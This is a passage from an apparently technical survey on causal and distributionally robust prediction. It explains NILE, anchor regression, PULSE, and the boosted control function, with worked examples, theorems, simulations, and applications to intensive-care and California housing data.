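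The calculation also requires knowing how A affects X at the new values of A. Let X = g(A) + H, and suppose the analyst knows that f is linear but only that g is continuous. If a new domain has a value of A outside the training range, g(A) could take any value there. The causal coefficient still has a risk of 1, but any other coefficient can have an arbitrarily large risk, and the analyst cannot calculate which coefficient is best. The same difficulty arises when A is a domain label such as a hospital, because a new hospital is a new category and the training data may not show how its policy affects X.

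### Inside and outside the training range

So far we have assumed that f is known at every test input, but an instrument can at best determine f at inputs that occur in training. If test inputs stay within that range, knowing f there is enough for distribution generalisation whenever every intervention preserves confounding or at least one removes it. In this case f can be nonlinear, and Christiansen and colleagues need no further assumption about its shape.

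Outside the range they also need the extrapolation condition mentioned earlier, that functions which agree on the training inputs agree everywhere. Without it, the error can be arbitrarily large. Suppose A and H are uniform between −1 and 1, so X lies between −2 and 2 in training, and a new hospital sets X to 3 for everyone. The function f(x) = x fits the training data, and so does a function that equals x up to 2 and then rises with a slope of 11, but they give 3 and 13 at the new input. Predicting 8 is off by 5 in either case, which adds 25 to the risk, and a steeper slope would make the error larger.

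Christiansen and colleagues use the same construction to prove that distribution generalisation to such inputs is impossible if f can be any continuous function. Assuming that X is normally distributed, and so has unlimited range, doesn't solve the problem in practice, because any finite sample has a largest and a smallest value.

Limiting how steep f can be gives a partial guarantee. Suppose no function in the class has a slope above K, and every test input lies within a distance d of a training input. Two functions that agree in training can then differ by at most 2dK at test. If at least one intervention removes confounding, a predictor that equals f on the training inputs has a worst-case risk that exceeds the minimum by at most

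4d²K² + 4dK√Var(ε).

With K = 2 and an error variance of 1, the bound is 0.96 for inputs 0.1 beyond the range and 24 for inputs 1 beyond it. The lowest worst-case risk is 1, so the guarantee is of little use except close to the training data. If every intervention removes confounding, the second term drops out and the bounds fall to 0.16 and 16. Christiansen and colleagues leave open whether tighter bounds are possible.

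Stronger assumptions make it possible to extrapolate further. In most regression models the noise is added after the function, as in Y = f(X) + ε, so the distribution of Y at one input gives information about f only at that input. *Engression* (Shen and Meinshausen, 2023) instead puts the noise inside the function, so that Y = g(X + η). The outcomes at one input then depend on g at neighbouring values too. *Progression* (2024) notes that if η is unbounded, the distribution of Y at a single input determines the whole of g. However, the model assumes that η is independent of X, and a hidden confounder would violate that assumption.

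*Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (2024) estimates upper and lower bounds on the function outside the training range rather than a single value. It also separates two tasks that are both called extrapolation: inferring the effect of an intervention from observational data, and evaluating a function at inputs outside the data. An instrument helps only with inferring the effect of an intervention.

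### NILE

Christiansen and colleagues built a method called NILE, short for Nonlinear Intervention-robust Linear Extrapolator, for a single input X and a single instrument A. It assumes that f is a smooth curve within the training range and continues as a straight line beyond it, with the slope it has at the edge. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Take the smallest and largest observed values of X as the ends of the range. Represent f within it as a weighted sum of k cubic splines, which are smooth, piecewise cubic curves.
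2. Build k splines of A as well. The k weights in f need at least k instruments, and these functions of A supply them.
3. Choose how strongly to penalise curvature in each set of splines by cross-validation, which tests predictions of Y on held-out parts of the training data.
4. For a given λ, choose the weights to minimise the squared residuals, plus λ times the squares of the part of the residuals that A predicts, plus the penalty on the curvature of f.
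5. Search for the smallest λ at which a test at the 5% level no longer finds that the residual depends on A. Multiply the curvature penalty by 1 + λ to keep its relative influence, and fit the weights again.
6. Extend the fitted curve as a straight line at both ends.

With λ = 0 this is ordinary penalised regression, and as λ grows it approaches two-stage least squares. The rule for choosing λ comes from PULSE, an estimator for linear models. Jakobsen (2021), in *Causality and Generalizability*, describes PULSE as a compromise between prediction error and the instrument condition. In Jakobsen's simulations, PULSE had lower mean squared error than competing estimators in some settings with weak instruments.

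When A has no effect on X, the rule reduces NILE to ordinary regression, which avoids the unstable estimates of two-stage least squares but keeps the confounding bias. Passing the test in step 5 is therefore weak evidence that the fitted curve is causal.

Christiansen and colleagues prove that the worst-case risk of NILE converges to the lowest possible as the sample grows, if at least one intervention removes confounding. The proof requires that f has the assumed form and that the splines of A satisfy a rank condition. It also assumes that the splines and the curvature penalties are fixed in advance, whereas the algorithm chooses them from the data.

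In the main simulations, each training set had 200 observations from

X = α₁A + α₂H + α₃ε_X,  Y = f(X) + 0.3H + 0.2ε_Y,

with all four sources uniform between −1 and 1 and the squares of the three coefficients adding up to 1. The researchers drew 100 causal functions at random, each linear outside the middle 90% of the training inputs. They then set X to fixed values between −2 and 2 and recorded the worst-case risk. The comparison methods were NPREGIV, a nonparametric instrumental-variable estimator, and ordinary regression with the same straight-line extension.

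Without confounding, λ averaged 0.015 and NILE matched ordinary regression. As confounding grew, average λ rose to 2.4 and then 5.1, and ordinary regression became increasingly biased. NPREGIV did slightly better than NILE within the training range but worse under strong interventions that moved X well outside it.

This advantage arises partly because the simulated functions satisfy NILE's assumption. A second experiment added curvature outside the range. NILE's errors increased with the curvature, but extending the curve as a straight line still helped when the assumption was badly wrong. None of these simulations tests whether the causal function is the right target, since setting X to a fixed value removes the confounding and makes f minimax by construction.

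Another comparison used only inputs within the training range. It used a standard test function for nonlinear instrumental-variable methods, with 40 simulated datasets at each sample size. NILE had lower errors than Kernel IV, DeepIV and two other instrumental-variable estimators. Some of these methods split the data between their two stages, but NILE still had lower errors when it used only half the data. Christiansen and colleagues suggest that NILE's method of choosing λ may explain the result.

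NILE would be hard to apply to patient records or images, which contain many inputs. In principle, the method extends to several inputs with multidimensional splines, but Christiansen and colleagues report that the computation becomes burdensome with even a few.

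## Anchor regression, between least squares and instrumental variables

When shifts are bounded, the coefficient with the lowest worst-case risk usually lies between the least-squares coefficient and the causal one. Anchor regression finds it by adding one penalty to least squares. The method requires an anchor A, an observed source of variation from outside the system, such as a hospital label or a date. An anchor resembles an instrument, but it may also affect the outcome or the hidden confounder directly.

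### The objective

Suppose every variable has mean 0, and let r = Y − Xᵀb be the residual. Write P_A r for the part of r that a linear regression on A explains. If A is a set of hospital labels, P_A r is the mean residual in each hospital. Rothenhäusler and colleagues choose b to minimise

E[(r − P_A r)²] + γ·E[(P_A r)²].

The first term measures the part of the residual that the anchor does not explain, and the second measures the part that it does. At γ = 1 the two add up to the training risk, so the method is least squares. As γ grows, the second term dominates and the solution approaches that of two-stage least squares. At γ = 0 the method removes the influence of A from both X and Y before regressing Y on X, which statisticians call adjusting for A.

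In the running example the residual is (1 − b)A + (2 − b)H, and the anchor explains the first part. The objective is therefore

γ(1 − b)² + (2 − b)²,

which is smallest at b = (2 + γ)/(1 + γ). This gives 2 at γ = 0, 1.5 at γ = 1, 1.1 at γ = 9 and 1 in the limit. The objective is also the formula for the risk in a domain where the mean square of A is γ. As the earlier tables showed, b = 1.1 has a lower risk than either alternative at s = 9 (0.90) and a slightly higher one than the causal coefficient at s = 25 (1.06).

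Ordinary regression software can do the calculation. The analyst splits each variable into the part that A explains and the rest, multiplies the first part by √γ, adds the two back together and runs least squares. When A consists of hospital labels, this moves the hospital averages further apart. The standard errors the software reports are not valid for the transformed data.

### Why the objective is a worst-case risk

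The theory assumes a linear model in which X, Y and H each depend on the others, on noise ε and on the anchor. A matrix M holds the direct effects of the anchor, so its contribution in training is MA. A test domain replaces MA with some other shift v that is uncorrelated with the noise. The main theorem of Rothenhäusler and colleagues states that, for every b, the anchor objective equals

sup over v in C_γ of E_v[(Y − Xᵀb)²], where C_γ = {v : E[vvᵀ] ⪯ γ·M·E[AAᵀ]·Mᵀ}.

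The symbol ⪯ means that in every direction the mean square of the shift is at most γ times what it was in training. So γ = 9 allows for shifts three times as large as those in the training data. The proof has three steps:

1. Solving the linear equations gives r = wᵀ(ε + v), where the vector w depends on b and on the model but not on the shift.
2. The noise has mean 0 and is uncorrelated with v, so the risk is E[(wᵀε)²] + E[(wᵀv)²]. The first term is the same in every domain. The second is at most γ·E[(wᵀMA)²], and the shift v = √γ·MA attains this maximum.
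3. In training, wᵀMA is the part of the residual that the anchor explains and wᵀε is the rest. Substituting them gives the objective.

The analyst never has to know M, w or anything about H.

### Anchors that are not valid instruments

The proof requires linearity and an anchor independent of the noise, but the anchor may affect any of the variables. M may have nonzero entries for Y, which violates the exclusion condition, or for H, which violates independence between the anchor and H.

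In the earlier case where A also affects the outcome directly, now with Y = X + A/2 + H, b approaches 1.5 instead of the causal value of 1 as γ grows. The risk at b = 1.5 is 0.25 however far A moves, whereas the risk of the causal coefficient is 1 + s/4. Using the true effect of X therefore gives worse predictions. In an example from Rothenhäusler and colleagues where the shifts acted on the hidden confounder, the causal coefficient also had a higher error than least squares, adjustment for A and anchor regression with γ = 5, whatever the size of the shift.

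When the instrument is invalid, the limiting coefficient no longer estimates the effect of X on Y, so a doctor cannot use it to decide whether to prescribe the drug. The guarantee is also limited to the combinations of shifts that the anchor produced in training. In the example, these are the combinations where the direct shift in Y is half as large as the shift in X. A second anchor with a different ratio of effects would extend the guarantee to more combinations, but Rothenhäusler and colleagues warn that using anchors whose shifts will not recur makes the predictor needlessly conservative.

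Whether any predictor can withstand unlimited shifts depends on what they call the projectability condition:

rank Cov(A, X) = rank [Cov(A, X) | Cov(A, Y)],

where the matrix on the right is Cov(A, X) with an extra column for Y. The ranks are equal exactly when some b leaves a residual uncorrelated with every anchor, so that the penalty can be zero. This is always possible if there are no more anchors than inputs and Cov(A, X) has full rank, even when the anchors are invalid instruments.

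With more anchors than inputs, the condition can fail. Let X = A₁ + A₂ + H and Y = X + A₂/2 + H, where both anchors have variance 1 and are independent. The residual Y − bX is uncorrelated with A₁ only if b = 1, and with A₂ only if b = 1.5. The penalty is smallest at b = 1.25, where it is still 0.125γ, so every predictor's worst-case risk grows without limit as γ increases. The over-identification tests described earlier check this same condition. They can't detect invalid instruments whose errors agree, but this matters less here because such anchors still allow a stable prediction.

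Anchor regression can sometimes give evidence that there is no confounding. If γ = 0 and the limit of large γ give the same coefficients, every γ in between does too. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that in that case the coefficients are the total causal effects of the inputs and no hidden variable confounds the inputs with the outcome. The proof assumes projectability, an acyclic model, an anchor acting on each input and no exact cancellation between effects. Without the last assumption, this conclusion can fail. In the running example, if Y = X + A + H, then Y = 2X, and every γ gives b = 2 although the causal coefficient is 1.

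### Choosing γ

To use the theorem, the analyst has to decide how large a shift to expect. If X, Y and A are jointly normal, a second interpretation of γ may help. The risk depends on the value of A, and anchor regression minimises a quantile of this risk set by γ. In the running example, the risk at A = a is (1 − b)²a² + (2 − b)². Since a² exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time, anchor regression with γ = 3.84 minimises the 95th percentile of the risk.

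For real data, Rothenhäusler and colleagues prefer to choose γ by cross-validation. They hold out whole levels of the anchor, such as entire days, and pick the γ that minimises a high quantile of the held-out error. This works if future domains differ from the training domains roughly as the training domains differ from each other.

They tried anchor regression on 17,379 hourly counts of bicycle rentals in Washington, predicting rentals from temperature, humidity and wind speed, with the date as the anchor. For the 90% quantile of the daily error, the best γ on held-out days was about 2, which reduced that quantile by 10% relative to least squares. For the 5% quantile the best γ was about 0.35, so protecting against large errors on some days meant losing some accuracy on days when the errors were small.

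A second application used data on gene activity in 13 human tissues. A penalised regression that explained 37% of the variance within a tissue explained none in another. Rothenhäusler and colleagues ranked the predictor genes by the smallest size each gene's coefficient reached as γ ran from 0 to 1. The top-ranked genes in one tissue reappeared in the others more often under this ranking than under one based on an ordinary penalised regression.

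### K-class estimators and PULSE

Economists had used the same formula since the 1950s for a different purpose. Let X and Y now stand for the data matrices and P for the matrix that projects onto the anchors. The K-class estimators, which include least squares and two-stage least squares, have the form

b = [XᵀWX]⁻¹XᵀWY, with W = I − κ(I − P).

Rearranging gives W = (1 − κ)·[I + κ/(1 − κ)·P]. Anchor regression has the same form with W = I + (γ − 1)P. The factor 1 − κ cancels from the estimator, so the two are identical when γ − 1 = κ/(1 − κ), or

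γ = 1/(1 − κ).

Thus κ = 0 is least squares, κ = 8/9 corresponds to γ = 9, and κ = 1 is two-stage least squares. Economists want κ to approach 1 as the sample grows, because otherwise the estimate does not converge to the causal coefficient. Jakobsen and Peters (2022), in *Distributional robustness of K-class estimators and the PULSE*, give a reason to keep κ below 1: a fixed κ minimises the worst-case risk over anchor shifts whose mean square is at most 1/(1 − κ) times the anchor's mean square in training. They extend this theorem to predictors that use some of the anchors as inputs. The theorem does not cover methods that choose κ from the data, such as the Fuller estimators, which economists often recommend for weak instruments.

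Their own estimator, PULSE, from which NILE takes its rule for choosing λ, also chooses κ from the data. It considers every coefficient for which a test at the 5% level does not reject zero correlation between the residual and the anchors, and takes the one with the lowest training error. The test statistic is

n · (mean of (P_A r)²)/(mean of r²),

the sample size times the share of the squared residual that the anchors explain. Searching all these coefficients directly would be difficult because they can form an irregular region. But Jakobsen and Peters prove that the solution is a K-class estimator whenever two-stage least squares passes the test comfortably. Since the statistic falls as γ rises, a computer can find the smallest acceptable γ by repeatedly halving an interval. If even two-stage least squares fails the test, the algorithm issues a warning, because an instrument may be invalid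 or the relation may be curved.

In the running example, ignoring sampling error, the smallest acceptable γ is about 5 with 100 observations, 16 with 1,000 and 51 with 10,000. This growth is sensible for estimating a causal effect, since PULSE approaches the causal coefficient as the sample grows. For prediction, γ should instead reflect the shifts the analyst expects, which don't depend on the size of the training sample.

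Jakobsen and Peters compared PULSE with other estimators in simulations with one input, 1 to 30 instruments, and 50 to 150 observations. PULSE had a lower mean squared error than two-stage least squares and the Fuller estimators mainly when the instruments were weak and the correlation due to confounding was 0.2 or less. Least squares did even better in those settings. When confounding was strong, PULSE beat least squares, and its advantage grew as the instruments got stronger.

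They then re-analysed three well-known economic studies. One relates protection against expropriation to national income in 64 countries, using the mortality of early European settlers as the instrument. In the simplest model, the estimated effect on log income per head was 0.52 with least squares, 0.66 with PULSE and 0.94 with two-stage least squares. In a model that added indicators for continents, least squares gave 0.42 and two-stage least squares 0.98. The test did not reject the least-squares estimate, so PULSE returned 0.42.

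In the other two studies, which concern the effect of schooling on wages, PULSE returned the least-squares estimate in every model. One of them uses the same college-proximity data on which the HSIC-X interval excluded the least-squares estimate. Jakobsen and Peters point out that PULSE may return the least-squares estimate because confounding is weak or because the test has too little power to detect it.

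### The intensive-care study

Londschien and colleagues applied anchor regression to the nine intensive-care databases introduced earlier. They predicted four outcomes from 100 to 200 features of each patient's recent history:

- circulatory failure within 8 hours
- acute kidney injury within 48 hours
- the logarithm of lactate in the blood 4 hours later, a sign of circulatory trouble
- the logarithm of creatinine 24 hours later, a sign of kidney trouble

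The researchers used six core databases from the United States, Switzerland, the Netherlands and Austria, training on five to test on the sixth. They reserved three less similar databases for testing: a group of hospitals around Chicago with sparser records, a Chinese children's hospital, and patients with suspected infections at another Chinese hospital. The anchor was the database label. Six labels give only five contrasts, too few to determine the causal coefficients of 100 features, but anchor regression with a finite γ still gives a single estimate.

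The study also introduced a nonlinear version, anchor boosting. Boosting adds up many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the previous ones. Anchor boosting uses the anchor objective to set each tree's predicted values. The worst-case theorem does not extend to trees, so Londschien and colleagues rely on the analogy with the linear case and on the fact that trees cannot extrapolate wildly, because they predict constant values beyond the training range.

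For the two yes-or-no outcomes, Londschien and colleagues follow *Distributional anchor regression* (Kook, Sick and Bühlmann, 2022), which extends the method to probabilistic predictions. It replaces the squared error with the negative log-likelihood and applies the penalty to the score residual, the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to the model's output. For a normal outcome with fixed variance, this is proportional to the ordinary residual. In the probit model for these outcomes, a patient with a predicted risk of 10% has a score residual of about 1.75 if the event occurs and −0.2 if it does not. These average to zero if 10% of such patients have the event, so the penalty discourages predictions that are systematically too high or too low in any one database.

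#### Gains over ordinary methods

With γ = 1, both methods reduce to their ordinary versions. For creatinine, raising γ reduced the mean squared error of boosting by about 1% in four of the test databases and by about 3% in the children's hospital. It reduced the error of the linear model by 1% to 3% in the Austrian database and the two Chinese ones. For kidney injury, the area under the precision-recall curve, a standard measure for rare events, improved by about 1% in some databases and about 4% in the children's hospital. Elsewhere there was often no gain. These results are for a well-chosen γ, and an analyst without data from the new hospital can't count on matching them.

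Londschien and colleagues judged whether such small percentages matter by asking how many of its own patients a hospital would need to train an equally good model. For creatinine, the best γ roughly doubled that number in several databases. They conclude that anchor regression helps most in hospitals least like those in the training data. The reduction in error at the children's hospital supports this, but the gain in patient numbers there was relatively small, and fewer than 100 of its patients were enough to match any of the anchor models for creatinine.

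#### Selecting γ and the anchor

The researchers selected γ by leaving out one training database at a time and minimising the average error on it. This usually gave a value between 1 and 4, which suited the core databases but was too small for the three unfamiliar ones. Minimising the largest error instead would be closer to the theory. But the databases differ in how predictable their patients are, and these differences were much larger than any gain from anchor regression, so the database with the largest error is not necessarily the one with the largest shift.

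Setting γ from an expected shift size was also difficult. The linear models included an ordinary penalty on large coefficients, and when the researchers made it ten times stronger, the best γ fell by a factor of about ten. They know of no explanation, but the result means that γ in a penalised model is not simply the ratio of test shifts to training shifts.

Londschien and colleagues also tried other anchors for predicting lactate, including individual patient identifiers, diagnosis codes, and combinations of ward, insurance type and year of admission. Hospitals usually assign diagnosis codes at the end of a stay, so the patient's condition affects them, which violates the main assumption about anchors. For every anchor, values of γ above 1 could still reduce the error in some databases. Londschien and colleagues take this as a sign that the method tolerates such violations. It could also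 mean that part of the benefit comes from evening out errors between groups of patients, whether or not the groups reflect an outside cause.

#### When local data replace outside data

A hospital that has some patients of its own can start from the anchor estimate β₀ and refit the model by minimising

Σ (y − xᵀβ)² + α‖β − β₀‖²

over its own patients, where α sets how closely the new coefficients stay to the old ones. For trees, the corresponding step averages the old and new values in each leaf.

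Londschien and colleagues varied the number of local patients and found three stages. With very few, the hospital does best using the outside model unchanged. With more, it does best refitting that model, and with enough, training only on its own patients. For the core databases other than the Austrian one, the outside data were as useful as about 1,500 to 15,000 local patients, and the point at which they stopped helping ranged from about 10,000 to 50,000 local patients. For lactate and creatinine in the children's hospital, the outside data were only as useful as about 100 local patients.

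### Data augmentation in place of an anchor

Many datasets do not record an anchor. In *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*, Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues (2025) propose making one by data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of the inputs. Each alteration g must leave the output of the causal function f unchanged, so that f(gx) = f(x). For example, rotating a photograph of a cat does not change the fact that it shows a cat.

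Let G be the random alteration, such as the angle of rotation. It changes X, it is independent of the hidden confounder because a computer drew it at random, and it has no effect on Y. G thus meets the three instrument conditions for the altered data. But since it never changes the outcome, it can show only which features have no effect on Y, and many functions satisfy the moment condition. Akbar and colleagues therefore minimise

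instrumental-variable risk + α · ordinary risk

on the altered data. For squared error and linear predictors this is anchor regression with G as the anchor and γ = 1 + 1/α.

The running example shows what the augmentation can achieve when A is not recorded and the inputs include W = H + N from the previous section, where N is independent noise with variance 1. W has no effect on Y, so the causal coefficients are 1 for X and 0 for W. The augmentation adds fresh noise G with variance 1 to W. In the table, the causal error is the mean squared difference between the fitted function and the causal function on the original inputs.

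| Method | Coefficient of X | Coefficient of W | Causal error | Sum of squared errors in the coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| Augmentation alone (γ = 1) | 1.40 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| Augmentation with γ = 9 | 1.48 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| Limit of large γ | 1.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The augmentation trains the predictor to ignore W but gives no information about the confounding of X. As the weight on W falls, the predictor relies more on X as evidence about H, and the coefficient of X moves further from 1. Akbar and colleagues prove that, for linear models with normally distributed variables, augmentation never increases the causal error and the extra penalty never increases it further. Both reduce it only if the augmentation alters features that carry information about the confounder. The proof concerns the causal error in the fourth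 column. Two of their three experiments instead weight errors in all coefficients equally, as in the last column, where a larger γ can increase the error.

In the main simulation, with 32 inputs, augmentation closed part of the gap between least squares and the causal function. The penalty closed more of it, while the instrumental-variable estimate alone was unstable. The augmentation covered all 31 directions in which the causal function does not change. This is a favourable setup, because knowing all these directions determines the causal coefficients up to a common factor. A further comparison with other methods included each direction with probability only 1/3.

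The second experiment used a physical device built by other researchers. A laptop screen displays nine-pixel images, and a light sensor records a voltage. A hidden variable controls two lamps, one shining on the webcam that records the image and the other on the sensor. The table gives the average error over 12 datasets. An error of 0 means the estimate matches the causal function, 0.5 means it is as bad as assuming that the image has no effect, and worse estimates approach 1. The ranges in the last column cover three ways of choosing γ.

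| Alteration | Least squares | Augmentation alone | Augmentation with the anchor penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotations and flips | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Random rearrangement of pixels | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.53–0.54 |
| Added noise | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.64–0.66 |
| All of these | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.51–0.57 |

The standard errors are about 0.08, so augmentation clearly helped, but adding the penalty did not significantly improve on it for any of the alterations. On the coloured digits, augmentation again beat ordinary training by a wide margin, and the version with the penalty and a cross-validated γ performed best of all the methods tested. The alterations there included small changes of hue, which is close to the misleading feature.

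## Predicting with fewer instruments than inputs

The intensive-care study had too few databases to determine the causal coefficients of its 100 or more features, and more patients from the same hospitals would not have helped. A predictor can still do well in a new hospital if that hospital differs from the training hospitals only in the ways the training hospitals differ from each other. Gnecco and colleagues developed the boosted control function for this situation.

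### Two inputs and one instrument

Take a model with two inputs, which we can think of as the doses of two drugs:

X₁ = Z + V₁,  X₂ = Z + V₂,  Y = X₁ + V₁.

A hospital's policy Z raises both doses equally. V₁ is hidden severity, which raises the first dose and the outcome, and V₂ is unrelated variation in the second dose. Let Z, V₁ and V₂ be independent and normal, with mean 0 and variance 1. The residual of a linear predictor b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ is

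(1 − b₁ − b₂)Z + (2 − b₁)V₁ − b₂V₂.

The residual is uncorrelated with Z whenever b₁ + b₂ = 1. The causal function X₁ satisfies this condition, but so does X₂, although the second drug has no effect. Requiring independence, which is stronger, does not help either, because Z drops out of the residual. A model with Y = X₂ + U and U = 2V₁ − V₂, in which Z is also a valid instrument, produces exactly the same data.

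This ambiguity is useful for prediction because every predictor with b₁ + b₂ = 1 has a risk that does not depend on Z, so the analyst can choose the most accurate of them. Such a predictor's risk is (2 − b₁)² + (1 − b₁)². This equals 5 for X₂, 1 for the causal function and 0.5 for the best choice, 1.5X₁ − 0.5X₂.

This predictor predicts better than the causal function because the policy cancels when one dose is subtracted from the other, leaving X₁ − X₂ = V₁ − V₂. A large difference is evidence of severity under any policy, and the best estimate of V₁ from it is (X₁ − X₂)/2. Adding that estimate to X₁ gives 1.5X₁ − 0.5X₂.

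Least squares gives the predictor 1.67X₁ − 0.33X₂, which also uses the doses as evidence of severity. Its residual is (V₁ + V₂ − Z)/3, so its risk rises with s, the mean square of Z.

| s in the test domain | Least squares | Causal function | 1.5X₁ − 0.5X₂ | Best linear predictor for that s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 (training) | 0.33 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 9 | 1.22 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
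| 25 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.49 |

Least squares is better than 1.5X₁ − 0.5X₂ only when s is below 2.5. At s = 9, even an analyst who knew s could improve on 0.5 by less than 0.03.

Anchor regression approaches the same coefficients, 1.5 and −0.5, as γ grows. Jakobsen and Peters prove their worst-case result for K-class estimators whether or not the instruments identify the causal coefficients. Their PULSE estimator still has a solution in this case, which is the most accurate set of coefficients that passes its test. They contrast PULSE with methods that run least squares on subsets of the inputs and look for an invariant subset. Those methods fail here because the residual is correlated with Z for every subset: the covariance is 1 with no inputs, −0.5 with X₁, 0.5 with X₂ and −0.33 with both.

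### The boosted control function

For curved functions and any number of inputs, Gnecco and colleagues use the model

X = MZ + V,  Y = f(X) + U,

where the matrix M holds the effects of Z on the p inputs. The errors U and V may depend on each other, which is how hidden confounding enters, but Z is independent of both. A new domain may change the distribution of Z, but not M, f or the joint distribution of U and V.

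The invariant most predictive function is the function with the lowest training risk among all those whose residual has the same distribution in every possible domain. As the earlier examples showed, the analyst cannot find it just by testing functions on the training data. The boosted control function is instead invariant by construction. Let γ(V) = E[U | V] be the part of the error that V predicts, and let the columns of R span the combinations of inputs that Z does not move, so that RᵀM = 0. The boosted control function is

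f*(x) = f(x) + E[γ(V) | RᵀX = Rᵀx].

In the example R is (1, −1), so RᵀX is the difference between the doses. In general RᵀX = RᵀV, and the residual is

Y − f*(X) = U − E[γ(V) | RᵀV].

This expression does not contain Z, so no change in Z's distribution can affect it.

Let q be the rank of M, the number of independent directions in which Z moves the inputs. If q = 0, all the evidence about the confounder is stable, and f* is the least-squares predictor E[Y | X]. If q = p, no combination of inputs is safe to use as evidence about the confounder, and f* is the causal function, provided U has mean 0. Between these extremes, f* gets closer to the causal function with each further direction in which the training domains move the inputs.

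### What the data must determine

The analyst can recover V as the part of X that Z does not explain, and then estimate

E[Y | X, V] = f(X) + γ(V).

The data may not show where f ends and γ begins. In the example this sum is X₁ + V₁, and since X₁ − X₂ = V₁ − V₂, it also equals

[X₁ + c(X₁ − X₂)] + [V₁ − c(V₁ − V₂)]

for any number c. The boosted control function keeps the first bracket and replaces the second with its best prediction from X₁ − X₂, which is (1/2 − c)(X₁ − X₂). The terms in c cancel, so every split gives 1.5X₁ − 0.5X₂.

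Gnecco and colleagues prove that the training distribution determines f* if and only if the following condition holds for all functions h and g: whenever h(X) + g(V) = 0, h depends on X only through RᵀX, or is constant if q = p. They give two sets of assumptions that guarantee this condition.

For a continuous Z, such as a measured policy, f and γ must be differentiable, and the possible values of V and Z must form a region with a convex interior and a boundary of probability zero. These conditions are enough because when Z varies while V stays fixed, g(V) stays constant, so h(X) must too. Therefore, h cannot change in any direction in which Z moves X.

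For a categorical Z, such as a hospital label, γ must be linear, and there must be q pairs of domains whose differences in average inputs span all the directions in which Z shifts the inputs. The two domains in each pair must also have some possible inputs in common. A patient record that could come from either hospital then corresponds to a different value of V at each, which lets the analyst separate the effect of X from that of V.

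Overlap fails in the earlier example, where A was −1 or 1 and the sign of X revealed the domain. Adding domains at A = 0 restores overlap, and f* is then the causal function. In hospital data, overlap fails if the inputs always reveal the hospital, for instance through a measurement that only one type of monitor produces. This is more likely when records contain more features.

### When the boosted control function is optimal

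Gnecco and colleagues show that f* has the lowest possible worst-case risk if some domains make the remaining evidence about the confounder almost worthless. The argument has three steps:

1. The risk of f* is the same in every domain. Call it R*.
2. In any one domain, the most accurate predictor is E[Y | X] for that domain. Its risk is lower than R* by E[(E[γ(V) | RᵀX] − E[γ(V) | X])²], which measures how much the moved inputs add to the evidence about the confounder.
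3. If this gap comes arbitrarily close to zero in some domains, every predictor has a worst-case risk of at least R*.

An invariant function has the same risk in training as in the worst case, so f* is also the invariant most predictive function.

In the example, the gap is 1/(4s + 2), which approaches zero as s grows. In training it is 0.17, which is the extra error from requiring invariance if nothing changes. More generally, Gnecco and colleagues prove that the gap can approach zero if Z may be normal with any variance and either (a) U and V are jointly normal or (b) γ is bounded and V has a density.

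Shifts of that size move the inputs far outside any finite training sample, so the theorem also requires the extrapolation assumption described earlier. The boosted control function makes it unnecessary to identify f in every direction, but we must still know how the function continues beyond the data.

### The ControlTwicing algorithm

To estimate f* from a sample, the analyst proceeds as follows:

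1. Regress X on Z, choosing M to minimise the squared error plus λ times the rank of M. Cross-validation sets λ. This gives estimates of M and q.
2. Subtract the fitted values from X to get V, and calculate R from the directions that the estimated M leaves unmoved.
3. Subtract the mean from Y and regress the result on V to get a first estimate of γ. Subtract this estimate from Y and regress what remains on X to estimate f. Then subtract the estimate of f from Y, regress on V again, and repeat for a set number of rounds.
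4. Regress the estimated γ(V) on RᵀX to get a function δ.
5. In a new domain, predict f(x) + δ(Rᵀx), which requires neither Z nor V.

The alternating regressions in step 3 make up the ControlTwicing algorithm. The name combines the control function with "twicing", John Tukey's term for fitting a model again to the residuals from the first fit. Any regression method can be used for f, γ and δ. Gnecco and colleagues mostly use ensembles of decision trees, with a linear γ in their simulations.

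The method depends heavily on the rank estimated in step 1. If Z shifts the inputs only slightly in some direction, the regression may miss that direction, and the method will then rely on an input combination that a larger shift would disturb. Gnecco and colleagues tested this step with 10 or 15 inputs, a true rank of 5 and between 100 and 5,000 observations. The estimated directions approached the true ones much faster when the effects of Z were strong, so weak instruments remain a problem even though the method needs fewer instruments.

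### Simulations

In the main simulation, Gnecco and colleagues used 10 inputs, a decision tree as the causal function and normal errors with strong confounding. They trained each method on 1,000 observations and then multiplied the standard deviation of Z by k, for k from 1 to 10. They averaged the results over 50 repetitions.

The confounder accounts for 4.00 of the error variance of 4.01. Since its link with V points in a random direction, a share (10 − q)/10 of it is on average predictable from the unmoved combinations. The ideal version of each predictor therefore has the following average risk:

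| Directions moved (q) | Least squares, no shift | Boosted control function, any shift | Causal function, any shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 4.01 |
| 5 | 1.01 | 2.01 | 4.01 |
| 7 | 1.41 | 2.81 | 4.01 |
| 10 | 2.01 | 4.01 | 4.01 |

The estimated boosted control function came close to its ideal version, and its error stayed roughly the same up to k = 10. It predicted better than the true causal function except at q = 10, where the two coincide. Least squares did better without a shift when Z moved the inputs in many directions, but it also lost the most accuracy under large shifts in those cases. The printed settings contain a mistake, since they give five exogenous variables throughout, and five variables cannot move the inputs in 7 or 10 directions.

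The design suits the method because Z has a linear effect that is equally strong in every direction it affects, which makes the rank easy to estimate. The causal function and the tree ensembles' predictions are also both constant far from the data, so extrapolation adds little error.

### House prices in California

The task in the real-data experiment is to predict median house value in 20,640 small areas from the 1990 US census. The seven inputs are income, house age, rooms per household, bedrooms per household, population, household size and average temperature. Latitude and longitude serve as Z. They can move the inputs in at most two directions, which leaves at least five combinations of inputs that the method can use as evidence about the confounder.

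Gnecco and colleagues divided the state at the 35th parallel and the 120th meridian to form 12 pairs of training and test regions. For each pair, they trained on a random 80% of the training region, tested on the other 20% and on the whole test region, and repeated this 10 times. They compared boosted trees fitted by least squares with a boosted control function built from the same kind of trees.

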